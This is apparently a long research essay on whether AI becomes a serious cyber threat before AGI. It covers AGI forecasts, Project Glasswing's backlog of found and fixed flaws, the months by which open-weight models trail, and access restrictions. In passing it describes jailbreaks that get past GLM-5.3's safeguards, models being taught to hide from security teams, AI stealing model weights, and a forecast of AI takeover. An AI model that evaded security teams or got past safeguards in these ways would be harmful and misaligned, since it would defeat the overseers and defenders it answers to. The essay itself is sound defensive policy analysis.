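Automated research could shorten the lead a lot. Suppose the doubling time is 3.6 months when AI reaches the 40-hour threshold, but AI's help with research then makes each doubling take 20% less time than the one before. The 5.6 doublings between level 3 and AGI would take about 13 months instead of 20. If doubling times kept shrinking at this rate, any number of further doublings could happen within the first 18 months.

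How much this shortens the lead depends on the definition of AGI. Under definition 2, AGI is the AI that replaces the best human researchers, so the largest speed-up would come after AGI and do little to shorten the lead. Under definition 3, most of the speed-up would probably come before AGI, so the gap between level 3 and AGI could shrink to months.

Definition 3 AGI might arrive very soon after definition 2 AGI. Lifland and colleagues expect definition 2 AGI in 2027, and they see a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They made this forecast after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as in the past, though METR said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not surprise it. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's own contribution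 was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 had been less than 4% in the most aggressive version of their model.

They used several methods to turn the estimate into a date for the automated researcher. Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste gave July or September 2027, without counting any further acceleration. Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to the simulated futures that matched the 1.7 figure, gave a median of February 2027. The methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement provides less support than it would if they were independent. If METR's estimate is too high, several of the dates are too early.

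Decrypt reported in October 2026 that Google DeepMind, by contrast, had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed the above-trend score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and organisational investment. But in an interview published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International.

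The two statements can both be true. If new ideas get harder to find, a company may need more and more help from AI to keep improving at the same rate. AI could then be a major factor in progress without accelerating it. Google DeepMind's experience may also differ from that of Anthropic, the company METR studied. The lead depends on whether the overall pace increases, and the October report is more informative about that because it gives measurements.

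Automated research could even lead to definition 2 AGI before AI becomes a level 3 threat to strong targets, because doing research teaches models little about hiding from a security team. The automated researchers could then help their owners teach models that skill, so the threat might follow soon after.

### If hacking skill can or cannot be built separately

People who think hacking can be separated from general ability should expect a longer lead, because someone could build a dangerous hacking system without waiting for AGI. They should also expect a weaker correlation between the two dates, because a single well-funded programme could bring the cyber threat forward, or a lack of interest could delay it, without affecting when AGI arrives. If the average lead is four years and the correlation is 0.3, the cyber threat has an 87% chance of coming first.

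If hacking is mostly a by-product of general ability, the cyber threat is likely to arrive only shortly before AGI, but the two dates are closely correlated. With an average lead of one year and a correlation of 0.95, the chance that the threat comes first is 85%. Two people could therefore disagree completely about how AI learns to hack and still give almost the same odds, though they would expect different gaps between the threat and AGI.

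| Assumptions | Average lead | Chance that the cyber threat comes first |
|---|---|---|
| The dates are independent | 2 years | 68% |
| The dates have a correlation of 0.8 | 2 years | 85% |
| Correlation of 0.8, all times halved | 1 year | 85% |
| Correlation of 0.8, all times doubled | 4 years | 85% |
| AGI also needs a breakthrough that hacking doesn't | 7 years | 98% |
| Hacking can be built separately | 4 years | 87% |
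| Hacking is a by-product of general ability | 1 year | 85% |

The odds in the table are high partly because every row assumes that the cyber threat comes first on average. Someone who thought level 3 was harder to reach than AGI would use a negative average gap, and the same formula would give odds below 50%. A strong correlation would then make AGI more likely to come first.

### When forecasters expect AGI

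In 2026, forecasts for AGI ranged from 2027 to the middle of the century. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028 (Croxton, 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’*). *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects other reactions to METR's report. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, who in 2019 was sceptical of confident claims that progress would be extremely rapid, now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months.

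A much larger panel expected AGI far later. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results from April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Experts gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039.

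The panel's definition explains some of the difference. Under it, an AI must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as a person. That is harder to meet than definition 1 but easier than definition 3. The question is also about when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it does. But these details can hardly explain a 20-year difference, since Lifland and colleagues think an even stronger AI could arrive before 2028.

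| Forecast | What it predicts | Date | Lead if AI reached level 2 at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that replaces the best AI researchers | Likely in 2027 | Up to a year |
| Sentinel, November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 | One to two years |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI by the panel's definition | 2047 | About 20 years |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AGI by the panel's definition | 2050 | About 23 years |

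The panel answered months before METR's report, and some of its shorter-term forecasts already look too slow. The median expert thought the best model's horizon at 80% success would be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview.

Such misses have been common. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd says that what company leaders predicted for the next six months would have been a good forecast for the next six to eighteen. In mathematics, the median AI researcher surveyed in December 2024 expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem,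 in about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

This record is a good reason to doubt a median of 2050, but it doesn't show that AGI is a year away. The largest surprises were in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. Forecasters did better on the wider economy, where Todd notes that most correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. Finding and exploiting flaws is much closer to mathematics than to ordinary office work in how easily software can check the results. If forecasters keep underestimating progress on tasks like these, they will be more wrong about the date of the cyber threat than about the date of definition 1 AGI, and the gap between the two will be longer than they expect.

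The forecasts also change often. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), almost everyone it tracked who changed their forecast in 2025 moved AGI later, and everyone who did so between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its forecast for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews forecasts from five groups of experts and concludes that none seems especially reliable. Because a forecast can shift by more than a year in three months, we can't use it to determine whether the gap will last one year or three.

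Politics could also change the length of the gap, so even a forecaster who is right about the technology could get it wrong. Lifland and colleagues' forecast for 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much, though they argue that companies urgently should. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, observes that people who predicted AI's technical progress well have done much worse on politics and geopolitics, which increasingly affect how AI develops.

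### Forecasts of cyber harm and AGI together

Nobody seems to have published a forecast of whether a serious cyber threat will come before AGI, and most forecasts of cyber harm leave AGI out. For *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, for example, GovAI surveyed a small group of security experts and skilled forecasters about worms, programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves. Their median estimate of the chance of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled when they assumed that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to write the exploits that the worst worms need. That scenario doesn't require AGI, and models have come much closer to that ability since GovAI ran the survey in 2025, before Mythos Preview.

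Another LEAP survey comes closer to a joint forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's predictions for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at intellectual and physical tasks, which would be AGI under any of the three definitions. The median expert predicted that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI would rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 if progress was slow and $70 billion if it was rapid.

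So experts expected losses to more than double even without AGI, and AGI to add only about half as much again. Many expected much of the increase to come from fraud using fake videos and personalised messages. That is mostly level 1 harm, which fits the slow future well, so we can learn little from the numbers about levels 2 and 3.

The same panel also estimated the odds of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by 2050, and a 50% chance of happening by 2035 if it happened at all. Multiplying the two gives about a 31% chance by 2035. The same calculation for the panel's AGI forecast gives only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, so the experts seem to think such an event is likely to come before AGI. But multiplying medians is a rough method, and the event need not be a cyberattack, though forecasters most often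 mentioned cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure as causes. An event that killed 50 people would also be far below level 4.

Forecasts of a catastrophe closer to level 4 are very low. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard that combines predictions by four leading AI models. In September 2026, the combined forecast was a 0.47% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity by the end of 2030. Assuming faster AI progress over the next six months than the models predicted raised their estimates by a factor of 1.42, to roughly 0.7%. If this figure is right and AGI arrives in 2027 or 2028, AGI will probably come well before any catastrophe on that scale. AI could still become able to cause one before AGI, because the dashboard only forecasts whether the harm will happen.

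Dean comes closest to forecasting hacking ability and AGI side by side. The forecast accompanied AI 2027, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Dean forecasts the hacking horizon of the best model at a fictional leading US company and how much that model speeds up progress in AI research.

| Date | Hacking horizon, in hours of a top five-person team | Speed of AI research progress, where 1 means no help from AI |
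|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 10 minutes | 1.05 |
| December 2025 | 50 minutes | 1.3 |
| December 2026 | 5 hours | 2 |
| April 2027 | 24 hours | 5 |
| August 2027 | 400 hours | 25 |
| December 2027 | 200,000 hours | 1,000 |

The hacking horizon doubles about every five months at first, and about every two weeks in the last four months of 2027. If growth is smooth between the dates in the table, the horizon passes 40 hours in about May 2027 and 2,000 hours in about September. That increase would take 20 months at METR's latest rate, rather than four.

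Progress seems to be running slightly behind the AI 2027 scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%. At 65% of the speed, the scenario's one-year path from automated coding to superintelligence would take about 18 months, with the events in the same order.

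But Dean's table can't show whether hacking and general ability will rise together. Dean projected the hacking horizon from scores on Cybench until models had solved all its puzzles. For later dates, Dean assumed that hacking ability was highly correlated with the speed-up in AI research, and used the research forecast to extend the hacking forecast. The jump in late 2027 follows from that assumption. If automated research mainly improved skills that software can check, models might still get better at finding and exploiting flaws as fast as the table projects, but fall further behind it at evading a company's security team.

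## What follows in practice if the cyber threat comes first

If AI becomes a serious cyber threat before it reaches AGI, machines will for a time find software flaws faster than people can fix them. AI will do most of the searching, but people will still have to check the reports, approve the fixes and install them on millions of computers. A longer gap between the cyber threat and AGI gives people more time for this work, but also gives attackers more time to exploit the remaining flaws. Which effect is larger depends on how fast people fix the flaws and how soon attackers get the same AI.

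### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

The best evidence on the speed of repair comes from Project Glasswing, which gave companies early access to Mythos Preview. Within weeks of its start in April 2026, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 severe vulnerabilities (rated high or critical), according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them severe. Several partners were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

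Repair was much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and by 22 May it had reported 530 severe flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. A repair took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic expected many more repairs soon, because maintainers normally get 90 days before the finder publishes a flaw.

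Companies that own their code can repair it faster than open-source projects can. In three weeks, people used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy, to repair more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to open source's reliance on volunteers and a formal reporting process. If so, a more intelligent AI would not remove the delay by itself.

By November, the gap between finding and fixing in open-source software had become enormous.

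| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models flagged, 2 November | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside experts had reviewed | 6,376 |
| Candidates that they confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Flaws that Anthropic had marked as fixed | 217 |

The 217 repairs were about 4% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to maintainers, who can only fix what they know about. By the end of the month, 629 repairs had been confirmed, or 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, compares the 217 repairs with all 37,966 findings in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) and calls the result "a staggering failure". That comparison is too harsh because the larger number counts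 candidates, most of which no outside expert had checked, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) makes clear.

None of these counts is very reliable. VulnCheck has traced 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic, twice as many as Anthropic had marked as fixed. In September, VulnCheck could not reconcile Anthropic's claim of 421 repairs with the company's own records. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, suspected "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. But even by the most favourable count, most of the reported flaws remain unrepaired.

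VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the count would also be low if the project had succeeded, since its purpose was for defenders to find the flaws before attackers did.

The shortage of people to check reports led Anthropic to change its approach. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) announced a free scanner that sends its findings straight to projects that sign up, leaving the maintainers to check them. The curl project had assessed 25 of its first 34 published reports by early November, according to VulnCheck. It rejected 19 and confirmed six, all of low severity. Less heavily audited projects may get more out of the scanner.

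A security patch protects a system only once it is installed, so a patched version of Linux doesn't help a power grid that runs an old version of Windows. The programmer jyn, in *a year to fix security*, considers installation the hard part, because critical systems often need a physical visit or a carefully staged update to avoid an outage.

### How long the head start lasts

Defenders' head start with a model ends when attackers can get one as good. Open-weight models matter most because anyone can download one, remove its safeguards and run it where no company can watch or cut off access. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimated that these models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI matched each open model with an earlier closed model that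 had similar results, then counted the months between their releases.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short security tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Short security tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched Opus 4.6 at hacking but only GPT-5.2 in overall ability. Opus 4.6 came out in February and GPT-5.2 the previous December, so Z.ai was about two months closer to the leaders in hacking than in overall ability. One model is weak evidence, but this is what one would expect if hacking ability can be somewhat ahead of general ability.

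AISI warned that it could not predict from its estimate how soon an open model would match Mythos Preview's big jump. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not match it in July, and its exploit writing was further behind than its network attacks. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, where the best earlier open model had scored 24%, but that is only one benchmark. On The Last Ones, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, against 28.5 for the leading American models.

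Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 only a few weeks later. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. The journalists Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's own figures, in which GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with the older Mythos Preview and found them close. In that comparison, according to Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the model produced 50 working exploits in 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview.

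On that test, the head start lasted less than five months, from early April to late August. It may have lasted longer for whole operations. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed only three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, though this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model.

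Five months was too short for maintainers to fix most of the open-source flaws. Just before Z.ai released the weights, outside experts had confirmed 4,576 of the flaws that Anthropic's models had found. Even if Anthropic's disputed figure of 421 repairs was right, maintainers had fixed fewer than one in ten. The partners probably had more success repairing their own products, as Mozilla's repairs to Firefox suggest.

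Other people also find the same flaws while they await repair. Between September and November, the number of Anthropic's findings marked as duplicates rose from two to 1,670. Some of that rise may come from delayed record-keeping, since Anthropic updates its records in large batches. But Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) confirms that rediscovery is becoming more common. From January 2027, Anthropic will publish severe flaws 30 days after reporting them instead of 90, and others after 45.

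The deadline matters because an attacker could find the same flaw before it is fixed. If the chance of that is 10% each month, it is 27% over three months, so a maintainer who finishes in 30 days instead of the full 90 cuts the risk from 27% to 10%. But if the maintainer can't finish in time, publication reveals the flaw to every attacker at once. Anthropic will negotiate later dates for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure systems.

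### Whether restricting access works

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to delay attackers, and GLM-5.3 shows that it did so only briefly. The restriction also kept the model from most defenders. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Saxe thinks the policy favored attackers, because they had an open-weight model that was nearly as good and that no company could stop them from using. Saxe expects an underground market in such models and the harnesses to run them, like the existing markets in malware and stolen passwords.

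How much the restriction hurt defenders depends on what the excluded ones could have done with the model. A hospital without programmers could not have repaired its suppliers' software anyway, and it benefits if the supplier is a Glasswing partner. A small software company lost more, because the public models it could use already find many flaws but miss the subtlest ones. Anthropic has gradually let in more defenders. It expanded the project in June (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*), and by October it had replaced it with three levels of access (Drew Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*).

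Riegler and colleagues accept that restricting a model is necessary but argue that it is not sufficient, because an attacker can build a better harness around a weaker model. They want whoever assembles the harness to be responsible for assessing what the whole system can do, a duty that current regulation doesn't clearly assign to anyone. This would be workable for a company that sells security tools but would do little about criminal gangs, which wouldn't comply.

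They also doubt that governments can tell which models to restrict. Researchers often use another AI to judge whether a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards, has worked. Riegler and colleagues aimed 225 automated attacks at Claude Sonnet 4, and the AI judge scored 40% as successful. A person who read those responses found no usable harmful content. The judge had given credit for polite, well-organised refusals. The same reader found harmful content in 45.8% of the attacks on GPT-4o. Only one person read the responses, but three automated graders using a stricter scoring guide also found a large difference between the models.

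In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before letting any foreign person use its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. Anthropic understood the order to be a response to a jailbreak that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It replied that the flaws were simple and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

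The government lifted the order on 30 June, about three weeks after the models went offline. CAISI had tested the models' safeguards and called them "extraordinarily strong", and Anthropic accepted conditions on detecting and reporting misuse. Three weeks is too short to show whether a lasting restriction would have slowed attackers. But the order hurt defenders immediately, since businesses and governments in allied countries lost the models without warning. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 worldwide on 16 June, while the models were still offline.

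Restrictions by one country or company therefore delay the spread of hacking capabilities by roughly the time it takes the next developer to catch up. A longer delay would require the developers of open-weight models to hold back too. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for only two weeks, while it tested the model with chosen security companies. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary limit with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable hacking models. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but nobody disputes that people can alter a model they have downloaded.

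The AI researcher Nathan Lambert is not convinced that this calls for a ban on open models. Blanco reports that he observed that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its release. This counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weaker evidence of safety because attacks with a privately run model are so hard to trace. The autumn rise in AI-assisted attacks did begin soon after the release, though most of those attacks didn't require a model this good.

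### Who gains in the long run

Even if defenders lose the first few years, they may win later. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe made the general argument in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019). In their simple model of attacks through software flaws, when both sides invest more, attackers benefit while investment is low and defenders benefit once it is high enough.

The reason is that a program contains a limited number of flaws. Suppose it has 100, and attackers and defenders search equally hard, each independently finding a share *p* of them. Defenders fix everything they find. Attackers are then left with the flaws they found and defenders missed, an average of 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*).

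| Share each side finds | Flaws left for attackers | Chance that at least one is left |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | Over 99% |
| 50% | 25 | Over 99% |
| 90% | 9 | Over 99% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

At first, more searching by both sides helps attackers, because defenders have not seen most of the flaws that attackers find. Once defenders have found more than half of the flaws, they have fixed most of what attackers find. But defenders are not reasonably safe until they have found nearly all the flaws, unless layers of defence force an attacker to combine several.

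Software today may be a long way from that point. If a large system has 10,000 flaws and each side finds a random 1%, attackers find 100, and defenders will have fixed only about one of those. Some pessimists conclude that patching is hopeless, and that if the internet does become unsafe, it will stay that way for five years or more. But when the two sides use similar models, they tend to find the same flaws, as Anthropic's duplicates suggest, so defenders who search first can remove many of the flaws that attackers would have found. This overlap makes a head start more valuable to defenders, but also shorter, because attackers find the same flaws sooner.

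The assumption that defenders fix everything they find is much less safe. If each side finds 99% of the flaws but defenders repair only a fifth of what they find, attackers can still use about 79 of every 100 flaws, instead of one. By this arithmetic, better AI for finding flaws could make things worse until repair catches up. Glasswing's record in open-source software is closer to this case than to the one in the table.

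Developers also keep adding flaws. Suppose they add ten a month and defenders remove 10% of the total each month. The number of flaws levels off at about 100, where removals equal additions. If defenders remove 50% a month, it levels off at 20. AI affects both additions and removals. Woodward and Rogoyski worry about "vibe-coding", in which people with little expertise have AI write their programs, and about attackers who plant malicious code in the public collections that programmers and AI agents draw on. If the number of new flaws each month doubles, defenders have to remove twice the share to keep the total from rising.

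But developers can run the same AI over new code before releasing it, which is why Schneier expected defenders to gain in the long run. Anthropic now expects the same. Any estimate of how long the transition will take is a guess, since some of the old software in power stations and hospitals will stay in use for decades. If AGI is a year or two away, most of the transition may happen after it arrives, with AI doing much more of the repair work. If AGI is twenty years away, people will have to do that work with something like today's tools.

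### Effects on the path to AGI

A cyber threat that comes first could also change when AGI arrives and who builds it. A thief who copied the weights of a leading model would have its abilities without paying to train it. AI has already broken into an AI company's systems, in the Hugging Face breach, but it is conjecture that someone could use AI to steal a leading developer's best model. Stealing a published model may save only about five months, if open-weight developers can match it within that time. Stealing an unreleased model, or the methods used to train it, would save more.

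Even five months could be important near AGI. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the best models' time horizons would become 2.6 times as long in that period. A theft probably wouldn't bring the first AGI forward by much, but it could leave more groups close to building one. Each would have less reason to slow down for safety, since a rival could overtake it. This too is conjecture, though the incentive is easy to see.

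There is some evidence that a visible threat brings caution. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3, and the US government briefly forced two models offline. But all three measures limited who could use a finished model, and none stopped a company from training the next one. A large attack might lead governments to restrict training as well, but that is conjecture. The public may not know which company's AI to blame, and AI companies can point to the flaws their models have helped to fix.

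The cyber threat might speed up AI development. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to the best models is becoming part of national defence, and that the June order showed how suddenly a country can lose it. They recommend guaranteed access, shared regional computing and open-weight models as a fallback, because few countries can afford to train a leading model of their own. Governments that follow this advice will spend more on AI, although spending on running existing models would do less to bring AGI closer than spending on training new ones.

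Attacks on infrastructure could delay AGI directly, since training a model takes a great deal of electricity and thousands of working processors. There is no evidence that this has happened yet, and the delay from a single attack would probably be small. A company that lost half its computing power for four months would lose two months' worth of computing. To delay AGI by years, attackers would have to keep many data centres or their power supplies out of action, which would be close to a level 4 attack. Hospitals and small utilities have much weaker security than the leading AI companies, so attacks would probably disrupt them long before disrupting AI research.
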